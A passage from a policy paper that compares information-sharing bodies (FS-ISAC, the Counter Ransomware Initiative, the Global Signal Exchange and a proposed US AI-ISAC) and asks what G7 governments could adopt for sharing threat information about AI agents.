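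The laws would also have done little in the GTG-1002 case. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the Californian and New York definitions would not have covered the campaign anyway, because it caused no known deaths and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage. The European reporting duty had applied since August 2025, and Anthropic had signed the Code, but it is not publicly known whether the company filed a report.

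The G7 governments could narrow these differences without changing the definitions. They could agree that any authority that receives a report of stolen model weights will tell the other members' cybersecurity agencies within a day. California and New York would first have to extend their reporting duty to thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

### What FS-ISAC shows

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation that banks and other financial companies set up in 1999. Its members come from more than seventy countries, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Their fees fund permanent analysts, and they can submit information without revealing their names to other members. The centre labels the information it sends out with the Traffic Light Protocol. Since 2018 it has also run a separate forum for central banks and supervisors.

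FS-ISAC has thus largely dealt with commercial secrecy and the lack of staff. It avoids most privacy problems because a hostile internet address or a piece of malware usually contains no information about a bank's customers. AI developers would find these problems harder to avoid, since much of their evidence consists of users' conversations.

Sharing classified information is still difficult, but a smaller group has made some progress. The largest American banks created a separate centre for attacks that could threaten the whole financial system. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that it has worked with US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to disrupt attacks on the sector. A few large companies can evidently get more access to secret information than a group with thousands of members could. However, the arrangement is American and does not show that a bank in Milan would receive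 the same warnings.

There is surprisingly little evidence of what information sharing has achieved in more than 25 years. In 2012 and 2013, attackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran flooded the websites of dozens of US banks with traffic. The banks shared the attacking addresses and their own defences through FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing body, so that later targets could prepare. No one appears to have measured how much damage this prevented.

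Better figures exist for the Global Signal Exchange, which Google helped launch in 2024 to fight online fraud. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that it has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and that about 60% of those it shared were new to the recipient. The G7 groups could easily count how much of what they share is new to the recipient. New information can still be useless, but an exchange is of little use to an agency that already has most of what it receives.

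### What the Counter Ransomware Initiative shows

The United States started the International Counter Ransomware Initiative in October 2021 with about thirty countries and the EU. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. The initiative had almost seventy members by 2024 and holds a summit about once a year.

The initiative's members divided up the work instead of creating a secretariat. Australia led a task force on operations. Lithuania offered a platform based on MISP for exchanging signs of attacks, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates built another. This is good evidence that a group of governments can share operational data without central staff. The initiative also mostly avoided classification problems, because a group this large can exchange only unclassified information.

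The International Counter Ransomware Initiative was not originally designed to address companies' fears about sharing information, since only governments and international organisations are members. In 2024, three years after its launch, it added a private-sector advisory panel led by Canada. A similar group on AI agents could not wait that long to add one, because the developers hold so much of the evidence.

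The clearest public result is a political declaration from 2023, in which about forty members said that their government institutions should not pay ransoms. There seem to be no public figures on how many attacks the two platforms helped to stop. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35% in 2024, to roughly $814 million. The initiative may have contributed, but so did police operations against large gangs and better backups at companies, and nobody has separated these effects.

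### The proposed American centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI and the White House's cyber office were to set it up. It would share information on threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure.

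In February 2026 the project was still an "ongoing policy dialogue". Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said he did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There appears to be no public announcement that the centre had opened by early December.

In July the White House announced a similar effort, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group could serve part of the centre's purpose, but a list of vulnerabilities does not identify who is exploiting them. On the day of the announcement, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an "AI threat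 fusion center".

Some in the industry doubt that a new body is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the existing sharing centres, including the one IT-ISAC runs for technology companies. These centres have members who trust each other and contracts that already work. But most of them serve a single industry, and an AI agent can attack a bank, a hospital and a water company in the same hour.

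Mittelsteadt and colleagues see other weaknesses in a centre run by one government. Its budget would be uncertain, companies might hesitate to give it chat logs, and it would have information on only part of an attack that crosses borders. The last problem matters most for the G7, and a US playbook could reduce it. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, published the playbook in January 2025 to cover voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents with companies and international partners. If the centre adopted it, the other G7 agencies could take part from the start, within any limits the companies set on their data.
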